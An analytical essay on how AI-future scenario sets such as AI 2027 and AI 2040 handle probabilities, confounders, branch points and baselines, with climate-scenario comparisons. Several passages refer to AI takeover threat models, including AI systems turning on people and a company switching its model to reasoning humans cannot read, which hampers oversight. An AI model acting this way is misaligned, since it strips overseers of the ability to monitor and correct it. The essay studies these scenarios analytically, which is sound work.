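In the example, 70% of the probability lies outside the scenario set, which can reverse a recommendation. A licensing law might raise the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points if companies automate their research by 2029, but lower it by 10 points if they don't, because it would then hold back useful products for little gain in safety. The expected gain is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points and the expected loss is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, so the law is a slight mistake on balance even though it does well in both endings.

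A slowdown can also happen without early automation. If governments would agree on one in 20% of the futures without early automation, those futures add 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The overall probability of a slowdown is then 0.32, compared with the 0.18 that a reader would estimate from the scenario alone.

The relative odds of the endings can also change with events in the world. A serious AI accident in 2027 might make companies more cautious, which would make automation by 2029 less likely. It might also make governments more willing to act if automation happened anyway, in which case both probabilities would have to change.

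People often lose track of which probability they are quoting. In their summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that AI 2040 gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo cites about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Multiplying the two gives a probability between 0.75% and 3% that the world adopts such a plan and meets catastrophe. The 15% does not cover the other 80–95% of futures, which worry Kokotajlo much more. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people.

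### A decision and the world that makes it

A difference between two endings shows the effect of a decision only if everything else at the branch point is equal. Writers can easily break this condition without noticing, because the causes of a decision keep affecting events after it is made.

Take another invented case, in which the hidden cause is political will, meaning how much cost and inconvenience officials, companies and voters will accept for the sake of safety. The story never mentions it. A policy succeeds if people are still in control of AI at the end:

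| Political will | Slowdown succeeds | Race succeeds | Effect of choosing the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Low | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

Governments tend to choose the slowdown when political will is high and to race when it is low. A writer who wants both endings to be believable will therefore put each policy in the world where a government would adopt it. Readers then compare 80% with 25% and attribute the 55-point difference to the slowdown.

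In the table, changing policy alone would raise a government's chance of success by 5 points if political will is low and by 40 if it is high. The rest of the 55-point difference between racing with low will and slowing down with high will comes from political will itself. If a racing country with low will acquired high will, its chance of success would rise from 25% to 40%, and switching to a slowdown would then add 40 points. If it switched first, the switch would add 5 points and the increase in will would add 50. Someone advising the low-will government might do better to spend the year building public support than drafting the treaty.

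Statisticians call such a hidden cause a confounder. Realism makes the problem worse, because a careful writer wants to explain why the leaders in one ending acted more wisely than those in the other. A close vote, as in AI 2027, is a good way to avoid this. The committee votes 6–4 one way in one ending and 6–4 the other way in the other, so only two members need to change their minds, which could happen in the same kind of committee and the same kind of country. A 9–1 vote to stop using Agent-4 would have suggested that OpenBrain had been a more cautious company all along. Political scientists compare places where a candidate barely won with places where the candidate barely lost for much the same reason.

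The close vote makes the two worlds nearly equal on the day of the decision, but the writers still choose what happens afterwards. Mowshowitz compares the slowdown ending to a last desperate throw in American football, and says the writers make things turn out well to show that success is possible in theory. The difference between extinction and survival therefore depends on the writers' later choices as well as on two votes.

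In AI 2040, the plans differ in more than the president's choice. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that America in Plan A is "blessed with some extra foresight and determination", which amounts to assuming high political will. Plan D, in which the president promises light regulation, doesn't make that assumption.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, gives a 95% chance of a great future after a ten-year slowdown carried out as well as in the scenario, 50% after a naive slowdown of the same length, and 20% with no slowdown. The naive slowdown imposes harsh limits on computing power without exempting safety research, because regulators can't distinguish it from work that makes AI more capable. By these estimates, slowing down at all accounts for 30 of the 75 points between the best case and no slowdown, and doing it well accounts for the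 other 45. A government can get the first 30 points with a treaty, but it needs good regulators for a decade to get the rest.

The 95% is also a flawed measure of the policy because it assumes the slowdown lasts ten years. The same post cites a co-author's estimate that an international deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within that time. If the deals that broke down or degraded did no better than a race, the chance of a great future from attempting Plan A would be 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5%. This figure is rough because some weakened deals would still do some good, while others could leave the world worse off than no slowdown would have, since companies would resume the race with far more computing power. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that they might have ten or even a hundred times as much. A fair comparison of policies starts from the same events and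 accounts for how often things would go wrong after the decision.

A partial remedy is to write more endings and change less in each. In the invented case, four stories instead of two would cover both policies under both levels of political will, and the 55-point mistake would be hard to make. *Additional research for Plan A* proposes something similar for AI 2040, with variants that change one or two of Plan A's assumptions. In one variant, regulators would limit AI mainly by restricting computing power rather than algorithms. That variant responds to a criticism by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the computing power that accumulates under Plan A "dry tinder".

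For smaller policies, the AI Futures Project suggests writing out the future one expects by default and then inserting the policy. If the ending stays the same, the writer can look for a future in which the policy does matter, and should then ask how likely that future is and how much the original story had to change to reach it. The project's list of awkward "what if" questions also suggests possible confounders, such as whether alignment is much harder than expected, whether the chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, and whether China has time to build its own chip industry. A slowdown might look excellent in a story that assumes convenient answers to all three.

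### Repeated runs and single stories

Simulations that people can run many times gain something more from common starting conditions. Consider a computer model of an AI race that ends each run with a safety score between 0 and 100. Let X be the score if governments slow down and Y the score if they race. The model starts each run with different conditions, such as how far ahead the leading company is and how good its security is, so both scores vary. What the researchers want to know is the average of X − Y, and how precisely they can estimate it depends on the variance of that difference:

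Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if each of the two scores has a standard deviation of 10, each has a variance of 100. The covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together, and equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.

If two policies' scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points and every run starts from newly drawn conditions, the scores are uncorrelated and the variance of their difference is 100 + 100 = 200. Researchers could instead run both policies from the same conditions, drawing new conditions for each pair of runs. If the scores within each pair have a correlation of 0.8, their covariance is 0.8 × 10 × 10 = 80, and the variance of the difference falls to 200 − 2 × 80 = 40. The standard deviation of the difference drops from about 14 points to about 6.

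Subtracting one policy's score from the other's within a matched pair cancels the luck they share. If the leading company has excellent security, for example, the world is safer under either policy, so both scores rise and the difference is unaffected. Ten matched pairs give an average difference with a standard error of √(40/10) = 2 points. Without matching, the researchers would need 50 runs of each policy for the same precision. If the true advantage of slowing down were 5 points, ten matched pairs would probably reveal it, while ten unmatched runs of each policy, with a standard error of about 4.5, would probably be inconclusive.

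Matching doesn't always help. A close Chinese rival might make a slowdown more successful, because both sides want a deal, but make a race more dangerous. The two scores would then move in opposite directions. If their correlation is −0.3, the variance of the difference is 200 + 60 = 260, compared with 200 for unrelated runs.

The starting conditions also have to change from one pair of runs to the next. Starting every run from the same opening would remove its influence on the scores just as well, but the researchers would learn only which policy is better from that opening. Crisis games that always use one briefing have this limitation. Their players also remember earlier runs, a problem computer models don't have. A group that has handled a robot attack under one policy can't handle it afresh under another, so the organisers need two groups, and differences between the people bring back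 some of the variation that matching was meant to remove.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a pair of written endings. Variance describes how results spread over repeated runs, and a writer who publishes one story for each policy has made only one run of each. Those runs aren't random either. The AI 2027 team threw away many drafts and kept the version it found most convincing, and a team that wanted the slowdown to fail could have written that ending just as carefully from the same opening. A shared opening makes the stories' assumptions easier to find, but it doesn't turn the difference between their endings into an estimate with a measurable error.

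The comparison would be better if several people, say ten, each received the same opening and wrote both endings, perhaps in random order. Someone who is gloomy about AI will probably be gloomy in both, so comparing each writer's two endings would remove some of the effect of temperament. The result would still only be an average of what the ten writers already believed about the world.

Even pairing each person's estimates might not work well for AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give nearly the same numbers for Plan A but very different ones for racing. A person's two estimates therefore don't rise and fall together, and the differences between them vary about as much as the estimates for racing alone. Pairing can't remove this disagreement, because it has more to do with how dangerous racing is than with general optimism.

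### Choosing the branch point

Some futures shouldn't share an opening at all. A world where AI progress is about to level off will usually look different, years earlier, from one where it is about to take off. Suppose a planner considers a plateau and a takeoff equally likely, and writes an opening in which AI already does half of all AI research by 2028. The planner thinks such an opening would occur in 60% of takeoff futures and 10% of plateau futures. Once it has occurred, the chance of a plateau is

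(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.05 / 0.35

or one in seven. A scenario with one ending of each kind would give them equal space, although the opening has already settled most of the question. It would also leave out 90% of the planner's plateau futures. The few that remain are peculiar ones in which progress raced ahead and then suddenly stopped, and a government would learn little from them about an ordinary slowdown in which investors gradually lose interest.

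The Centre for Future Generations avoided this by giving The Plateau and Take-off separate openings. The drawback is that readers can't attribute the difference between them to any one event, but no single event would have explained it anyway. The AI Futures Project says that anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of its method, and that this is part of why it writes scenarios with different initial conditions as well as different branch points.

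The date of the branch matters as much as the opening, because readers can't see what would have happened if someone had chosen differently before that date. When the committee votes in AI 2027, OpenBrain has already lost Agent-2 to Chinese spies and replaced readable English reasoning with a form that people can't follow. In the slowdown ending, the company recovers largely by going back to English. This suggests that abandoning English, which happens in both endings, may have mattered more than the vote.

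A late branch also puts policies that work early at a disadvantage. The AI Futures Project judged a liability law by whether it would resolve OpenBrain's dilemma in the autumn of 2027, when Agent-4 was already running. It acknowledged that the law might have prevented some risky public releases before then. A scenario that branched in 2026, with Congress passing the law in one ending and rejecting it in the other, would have let the writers follow the law's effects on what OpenBrain built.

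AI 2040 branches earlier in its story, about a year before AI companies are due to automate their research. A member of the team writes in the discussion below *Additional research for Plan A* that things look very good if the deal starts at that point and "even better" if it starts significantly earlier, because secret projects become much more worrying once an intelligence explosion is well under way. The scenario can't show this advantage, since nobody in it gets to choose before 2029. The team member adds that a deal is more feasible later, when AI has had larger effects and there is more political will. Comparing a deal in 2027 with one in 2029 would therefore be confounded again, because political will would change along with the date.

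A drawback of an earlier branch is that more can happen between the decision and the ending. If each year after the branch brings one important event that could go either way, a story that ends two years later is one of 4 possible continuations, and a story that ends eight years later is one of 256. A reader of the longer story has far less reason to think its ending is typical of the policy, and Plan A runs longer still, for eleven years after the president's choice.

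Writers can get some of the benefit of both early and late branch points by branching twice. In AI 2027, OpenBrain could either keep or abandon readable reasoning in March 2027, and the committee could then vote either way in October, which makes four endings. If the two votes led to similar results when the company had kept readable reasoning, the March decision would deserve more government attention than the October one. Safety staff could also have read Agent-4's plans months earlier, in which case the committee might not need to meet.

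## How scenario sets try not to pronounce on what will happen

The most common way to stop readers from mistaking a story for a forecast is to add endings, which also lets them compare more choices. Writers can also leave out probabilities or state them openly, label recommendations separately from predictions, and show where someone could have chosen differently.

| Exercise | Futures offered | Probabilities | Advice or prediction | Visible decision points |
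|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Five | None | Disclaims both | Few; UK policy is left out |
| Centre for Future Generations | Ten endings in five pairs | None | Recommends no ending | One branch per pair, not always a decision |
| AI 2027 | Two endings | For dates, not for the endings | Prediction; disclaims advice | A committee's vote |
| AI 2040 | Five policies | Odds from each author | Both, with a supplement to separate them | A president's choice |
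| Ottawa workshop | Five | In words only | Advice in separate lists | Few; the worlds are finished |
| RAND's games | Open | None | Preparedness | Each turn |

Scenario writers who say they aren't predicting the future still make some predictions. In its foreword, the Government Office for Science calls its scenarios tools and not predictions, then adds that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030. Its first key finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. These statements are compatible with the disclaimer because the Office predicts what its five futures have in common, not which one will happen, but anyone who quotes only the key findings is quoting a forecast.

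Readers may also expect forecasts from a government. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021), a paper on energy scenarios, describes government-commissioned scenarios as mostly predictive. They are meant to coordinate public policy with private investment, and they stay close to the political consensus to be credible. The Office has a similar purpose when it asks departments to use its AI scenarios as a common baseline. This makes their plans more consistent, but it also means that a future outside the five scenarios would surprise every department at once.

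### The argument over probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, rather than about which was more probable. Suppose a minister receives five scenarios marked 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The minister and officials will probably spend most of their time on the first and write a plan for it, even though it is as likely as not to be wrong. The 5% scenario may leave the government the least time to react. Sarma and colleagues warn against basing plans on comfortable futures that seem probable, and say that plans made for harder futures often work well in easier ones.

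A deeper objection to giving scenarios probabilities is that nobody knows what the probabilities are. The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data will not settle it. A figure of 15% would look like a measurement when it was only somebody's impression. Readers would also need to know how far events could depart from the story and still count, since the chance that every detail comes true is close to zero.

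However, a government with a limited budget has to weigh the futures somehow. Suppose a backup system costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage in only one of five scenarios. It is worth buying if that scenario has more than a 10% chance. An official who treats the five as equally likely would give it 20% and buy the system, while one who gives it 2% would not. Leaving out probabilities therefore passes the judgement from researchers who spent a year on the question to an official who may not notice making it.

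Leaving out probabilities also makes a writer harder to hold to account. If a writer often gives events a 15% chance, readers can check how many of them happen, but they can't do this when a writer only calls futures plausible. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a serious analysis would have given a probability to each unlikely step in the story.

Opponents of probabilities can reply that the official needs only the break-even figure. It is easier to judge whether a scenario has more than a 10% chance than to say whether the chance is 12% or 17%. A break-even figure works well for a backup system, but less well for a policy that helps in two futures and does harm in two others.

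Some economists combine scenarios with explicit weights. In *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), the starting point is a statistical model's forecast, *p*(*y*), which gives a probability density for each value of some outcome *y*, such as economic growth. Each scenario then tilts that forecast towards the results it describes:

f(y) = [α₀c₀w₀(y) + α₁c₁w₁(y) + … + αⱼcⱼwⱼ(y)] × p(y)

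Here α is the weight on a scenario, *w* is its tilt, and *c* is a constant that makes the scenario's probabilities add up to 100%. For example, an economist might give a weight of 50% to a forecast centred on 2% growth, 30% to a boom of 3%, and 20% to a recession of −1%. Average growth is then 1.7%, but the combined forecast still shows the recession as a separate possibility. Someone testing whether banks could survive a recession can give that scenario more weight.

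There is no well-tested statistical model of AI takeoff to adjust, so the results would depend almost entirely on the weights. AI 2040 publishes its authors' odds anyway, and their disagreements at least show readers how little they should rely on the exact figures.

The two sides are partly worried about different stages of planning. Probabilities are most likely to narrow a discussion if people see them before thinking through the less likely futures. They are most useful afterwards, when people must choose what to fund. A scenario set could therefore put its probabilities in a separate document for readers to open after working through the scenarios.

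### What experiments show about imagined futures

Psychologists have tested how stories affect people's estimates, though seldom with anything as long as an AI scenario. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

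The invasion and suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens every time both do. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for both together and only 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason why relations might break down.

Tversky and Kahneman published this result in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), along with their better-known question about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned about social justice as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Marcus compares the appeal of AI 2027 to this mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. People make it less often when they count cases. In a question about heart attacks, 65% of participants made the mistake when they estimated percentages, but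 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. Workshop organisers could likewise ask participants to imagine 100 possible futures and say how many contain each event.

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll had people imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. A second experiment, on a college football team's season, gave a similar result. But each person imagined only one outcome, so the experiments can't show whether reading two opposite endings would cancel the effect.

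The number of stories about a kind of future can also affect how likely readers think it is. According to support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event it describes. "Unpacking" a description into several parts usually raises the total. When they asked students what share of American deaths came from natural causes, the average answer was 58%. When students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of about 92%. But unpacking also raised the estimate for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%, when the true figure was about 8%. Three separate stories about AI disasters could therefore make a reader's estimate of the risk more accurate if it was too low, or less accurate if it was already too high.

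Readers also give too little thought to whatever is missing. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. With the full diagram, people put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". When the researchers removed several branches, that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. A scenario set has the same weakness, even if it opens with a note that other futures are possible.

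A single story can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people fail to move far enough. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune land on a number and then answered an unrelated question. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Planners are advised to start from the record of similar projects, but this advice is hard to follow for superintelligence because no similar projects exist.

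The evidence is mixed on whether showing people several scenarios helps. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use one bias against another, because the detail that makes a story too believable can also persuade overconfident people to take an unwelcome future seriously. In his experiments, scenarios tended to widen the ranges people gave for uncertain quantities.

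Later experiments were less encouraging. *Forecasting* (2020), a review, describes an experiment in which people received no scenarios, an optimistic scenario, a pessimistic one or both, and responded differently to good and bad futures. In further experiments, participants saw opposing scenarios one after the other. Seeing the opposite scenario pushed their forecasts further towards the extremes, a contrast effect, whereas anchoring on the first scenario should have held later forecasts back. The review calls the benefits for accuracy "only circumstantial". In one of the studies, by Paul Goodwin and colleagues in 2019, optimistic and pessimistic scenarios made both demand forecasts and production decisions worse.

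These participants were predicting sales and had past figures to work from, so the results may not carry over to a workshop about AI. But a second ending can't be relied on to make readers more moderate.

### Ten likely steps and one unlikely story

Even a story made of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If a scenario has ten steps, each has a 90% chance, and they are independent, the chance that all ten happen is

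0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35%. A reader who agrees with every step may be surprised to learn that the whole story will probably not happen.

The steps of a good story are seldom independent, however, because earlier events make later ones more or less likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI research turns out to be easy to automate and a 20% chance that it turns out to be hard. Each step has a 98% chance in the easy case and a 58% chance in the hard case, so its overall chance is still 90%. The chance of all ten is now 0.8 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.58¹⁰, or about 65%. Other kinds of dependence could bring it as high as 90% or as low as zero. But if 90% is the chance of each step given that all the previous ones have happened, multiplying gives the correct answer of 35%, whether or not the steps are independent.

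Marcus applies the argument to AI 2027 with lower probabilities, giving each of eight critical conditions a 5% chance, which Marcus calls generous. Multiplying them gives 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus assumes the conditions are independent for simplicity, but that assumption greatly affects the result. If the first condition has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is 0.05 × 0.7⁷, or about 0.4%, which is still low but roughly 100 million times as high.

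Some of the conditions also no longer look unlikely. Marcus doubted that agents would greatly help with AI research by the end of 2025. By August 2026, AI systems were carrying out about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work by themselves. This was somewhat later than in the story, but a late step often only delays the steps after it. Marcus makes this point too, but also says that the whole scenario fails if any single step doesn't happen.

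The more serious problem is Marcus's conclusion that the chance of AI replacing humanity within a decade is indistinguishable from zero. The multiplication gives the probability of only one route to that outcome. There could be hundreds of others, with different companies, different dates and no stolen models. If 50 routes each had a 0.4% chance and no two could happen together, the chance of the outcome would be 20%. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the chance of an AI takeover directly or add up the probabilities of the routes.

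Defenders of detailed scenarios reply that they write the details to find mistakes. AI Futures Project's *Our first project AI 2027* says the whole point was to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia. AI 2027 also argues that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right, and that a complete picture can reveal questions its writers had missed. In AI 2040, for example, the writers discovered only while plotting the story that their treaty needed inspection technology that did not yet exist.

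This is a strong defence of writing detailed scenarios, but a weaker defence of their effect on readers. A writer who gets stuck on a treaty learns that something is missing, but readers see the repaired version, in which each event leads smoothly to the next. The experiments suggest that such a story will seem more likely than it should.

### Two endings, but how many futures?

AI 2027 has two endings, but its team describes the story as one of many possible futures and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The team also calls the scenario its best guess and aims for predictive accuracy, so readers have some basis for treating it as a prediction. The summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* uses the words "we think" and then presents the events up to superintelligence in early 2028 as a single sequence. A review in Inference Magazine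 recommends reading AI 2027 both as a scenario forecast and as speculative fiction.

Published responses to the two endings differed, and at least one prominent critic, Marcus, treated one ending as the whole scenario. Marcus complains that the team describes no other scenarios, then acknowledges in a footnote that there are two and that the criticism concerns the darker one. Marcus also says that the story never considers working with China. But in the slowdown ending, diplomats discuss a joint research project, an international regulator and a pause, and in 2028 the two countries' AI systems negotiate a deal.

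The blogger Sergey, in *LessDoom*, instead read the two endings as advice. He argues that if one ending brings abundance and democracy and everyone dies in the other, most readers will ignore the disclaimers and see a policy endorsement. He also thinks the set omits the main risk of slowing down, that Chinese laboratories might win, and asks the team to write that ending. The slowdown ending does include some of this risk, because America's lead disappears by December 2027. But the lead then returns, largely because the government has merged the American companies' computing power, so readers never see a future in which the gamble of slowing down fails.

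*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the race ending as the only realistic path and calls the slowdown "an exercise in hope". On this reading, only the race ending is a forecast, and the slowdown is something to hope for. The AI 2027 team would partly agree, since it wrote the race ending first, but the scenario still presents the two endings as equals, with a button for each at the branch point.

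Some objections apply to both endings, so choosing between them can't answer those objections. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik (2025) argues that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Vitalik finds this inconsistent with the medical progress in the same scenario, where cancer and even ageing are cured by 2029. In a future with much stronger defences, events would have to differ well before the committee votes.

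Another objection is political. Marcus fears that frightening scenarios make superintelligence seem inevitable and achievable only by today's companies, which helps those companies raise money and encourages governments to race. The slowdown ending does little to answer this, because OpenBrain still builds superintelligence, only a few months later. To show that superintelligence is not inevitable, a set needs at least one future in which people decide not to build it or find that they can't. AI 2040's shutdown plan and CFG's Plateau come closer, although development continues in secret in the first and some AI keeps improving in the second.

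### Polyscene: one scenario for each reachable outcome

Abdelwahed and colleagues try to reduce how much writers' habits influence which futures get a story. Their program, Polyscene, generates a scenario for every outcome it can reach from a given starting situation and does not rank the scenarios by likelihood. An analyst first describes that situation, the events that could happen and what each actor wants. The analyst also chooses the "drivers", the factors whose final values distinguish the futures, and sets the maximum number of events in a story.

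In a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise, the United States can resupply Israel only after a war breaks out, and the oil producers impose an embargo only after the resupply. The two drivers are whether the producers stay united and whether there is a war. Polyscene searches the possible sequences of events and rejects any that break its rules:

- An actor's move has to serve its own goals, respond to another actor or prepare for a later move that does one of these.
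- The events have to form one connected story.
- No two facts may contradict each other, so an embargo can't continue after the producers split up.
- Something the organisation cares about has to change, and the outcome has to differ from the one it expects.

If several stories end with the same values for the drivers, Polyscene keeps only one. When a story can have at most three events, the Shell example has 14 possible sequences, including the one with no events, and Polyscene returns two scenarios. In one, war leads to resupply and an embargo; in the other, the producers split and the importing country's economy grows.

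The researchers then tried the method on real conflicts, using news data and 65 types of event to describe relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can end at war or at peace, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations. With five events, Polyscene reached eight of these combinations, and five pairs went to war in at least one of them. Three of those five pairs had fought by 1 January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two had not, nor had any of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in all eight combinations.

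Five of the 15 pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three wars. But the researchers built the model after the wars and chose the six countries themselves, so this figure greatly overstates the evidence. They set their thresholds with news from 2020 and present the result as an illustration, not a standalone test. A well-informed analyst in 2021 might also have named most of the same pairs.

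Some of the stories reach the right outcome through a strange sequence of events. In one, Ukraine asks Iran for support and threatens Russia, which then masses its forces and attacks. An official who prepared for this story would have expected the war but misunderstood how it would start. The Russia-Ukraine and Iran-United States wars, which overlapped in June 2025, appear together only when the budget rises to seven events.

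The second test concerned manufacturers whose parts came through Suez, Panama or Baltimore's port, and a refiner whose crude oil came through the Strait of Hormuz. Polyscene produced three outcomes for each of the four routes. The researchers count three of the 12 as having happened by 2026, one each for Suez, Panama and Baltimore. They exclude a fourth, the Ever Given's blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021, because they had used it to set their thresholds.

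Polyscene missed the most costly result for manufacturers at Suez. Tesla, Volvo and others stopped production at European plants in January 2024, but in the model a stoppage takes more than five events to reach. At Panama, it correctly included ships avoiding the canal, but with a blockage as the cause instead of the actual drought. It also could not have shown Maersk moving cargo across Panama by rail, because the researchers had not included a railway.

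Leaving out a ranking therefore does not make the set neutral. A budget of five allows a chain of five events with a 10% chance each but excludes a chain of ten events with a 90% chance each. If the events are independent, the first chain has a 1 in 100,000 chance and the second has a 35% chance. A larger budget would fix that, though it would take more computing time, but it would not add events that the analyst never thought of. If a model of AI governance had no event in which a government takes over the AI companies, Polyscene could not produce that future at any budget.

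## When the shared baseline is wrong

Scenario writers must start from a picture of the present, and a mistake in that picture can spread to every future they describe. Climate researchers know this problem well because they use common sets of scenarios and replace them every few years. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) lists one of those sets, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, as an influence on its AI scenarios. CFG's scenarios begin in mid-2025, so by December 2026 about a year and a half of them can be compared with actual events.

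### Five storylines with one history

*The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) describes five ways the world could develop by 2100: sustainable growth, a middle road, rivalry between regions, deepening inequality, and growth fuelled by coal, oil and gas. Experts wrote a storyline for each and turned it into tables of model settings, such as how quickly technologies improve. Others projected population for each storyline. Three teams projected economic growth, and the organisers chose one team's figures for everyone to use. Six modelling groups then worked out energy use, land use and emissions.

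For each storyline, the organisers picked one group's result as the "marker" for later studies, because few researchers can analyse every result. The marker is not a middle estimate. Comparing it with the other groups' results for the same storyline shows how much of a result depends on the model and how much on the storyline. CFG's readers can't make this comparison, because CFG wrote each opening only once.

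The models' figures differ even for the present, so researchers adjust them to match in a common base year, a step called harmonisation. Suppose the world emitted 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the base year, but one model gives 42 and another 38. Researchers lower the first by 2 and raise the second by 2, and can phase out these corrections over later decades. Without this step, someone comparing storylines from the two models would mistake a difference between models for a difference between futures.

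Harmonisation corrects the starting level but not the growth rate. If both models assume growth of 2% a year and emissions really grow by 1%, both will be about 4.6 billion tonnes too high after ten years.

### Growth that fell short

*IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) checked baseline scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In climate research, a baseline scenario is a future without new climate policy. From 2005 to 2017, actual emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines for the IPCC's fifth report and 73% of those built on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways.

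To find the cause, they split emissions into four factors:

CO₂ = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (CO₂ / energy)

If growth is measured continuously, the growth rates of the four factors add up to the growth rate of emissions. For example, if population grows by 1.2% a year and GDP per person by 2%, while energy per unit of GDP falls by 1.5% and CO₂ per unit of energy stays the same, emissions grow by 1.7%. If GDP per person grows by only 1.5%, emissions grow by 1.2%.

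The population projections were quite accurate, and so were the worldwide figures for energy per unit of GDP. Most of the error came from GDP per person. The recession of 2008 and 2009 explains nearly all of that error in rich countries, but very little of it in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

The five storylines were meant to cover very different economic futures, but the baselines built on them all overestimated growth per person in every region. A varied set of scenarios can therefore share an error that comparing them with each other would not reveal.

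It is also hard for later growth to make up for such an error. If growth falls short of the projection by one percentage point a year for 15 years, catching up over the next 20 years requires exceeding the projection by 15/20 = 0.75 points every year. Catching up over 80 years requires 15/80 ≈ 0.19 points. Burgess and colleagues doubted that even the slower catch-up would happen, given ageing populations, debt and likely further crises.

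### The highest pathway as "business as usual"

A longer dispute concerned RCP8.5, a pathway with very high emissions and no climate policy. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) write in *Factcheck* that its developers meant it to represent about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available in 2011. Global emissions had just risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by almost half, so heavy coal use in the future seemed realistic. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. Then their growth flattened, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, a medium pathway.

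Some researchers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Burgess and colleagues complained that studies often compared a very high emissions pathway with a very low one, which made the whole difference look like the benefit of cutting emissions. Readers comparing two endings of an AI scenario make the same mistake if they attribute every difference between the endings to one decision.

*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) estimates the size of the mistake by running old and new pathways through the same simple climate model. Warming by 2100 is 4.7°C under the successor to RCP8.5, 2.9°C under a new pathway with today's policies frozen, and 1.8°C under a new low pathway. Moving to the low pathway seems to prevent 2.9°C of warming if the old extreme is the reference, but only 1.1°C if today's policies are. Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of the gap between the two references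 to real progress in cutting emissions, and roughly 1°C to the mistake of using a reference that had never been likely.

Detlef van Vuuren, who helped to develop both the old and the new pathways, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was always a "low-probability, high-risk scenario". It should not be called business as usual, but it is worth studying because some dangers appear only at high levels of warming. Warming can also release more greenhouse gases, so the climate could reach an extreme state with lower human emissions than RCP8.5 assumes.

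Schwalm and colleagues made a bolder defence in 2020, arguing that total emissions under current policies would stay closer to RCP8.5 than to the other pathways until 2050. Burgess and colleagues replied that this result depended on land-use emissions much higher than those in any Shared Socioeconomic Pathway. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* also counts against their defence, because in one set of probabilistic projections the chance of exceeding the emissions of RCP8.5's successor in 2100 is well below 1%.

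Matthew Burgess told CU Boulder (2020) that policy based on anticipating the future should use "the most realistic scenarios possible". The study accepts deliberately extreme scenarios for exploration, so the disagreement is largely about how scenarios are labelled. A flood planner can test a sea wall against an extreme pathway, but an economist who uses the same pathway to value a carbon tax will get the wrong answer.

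### What the newest climate scenarios changed

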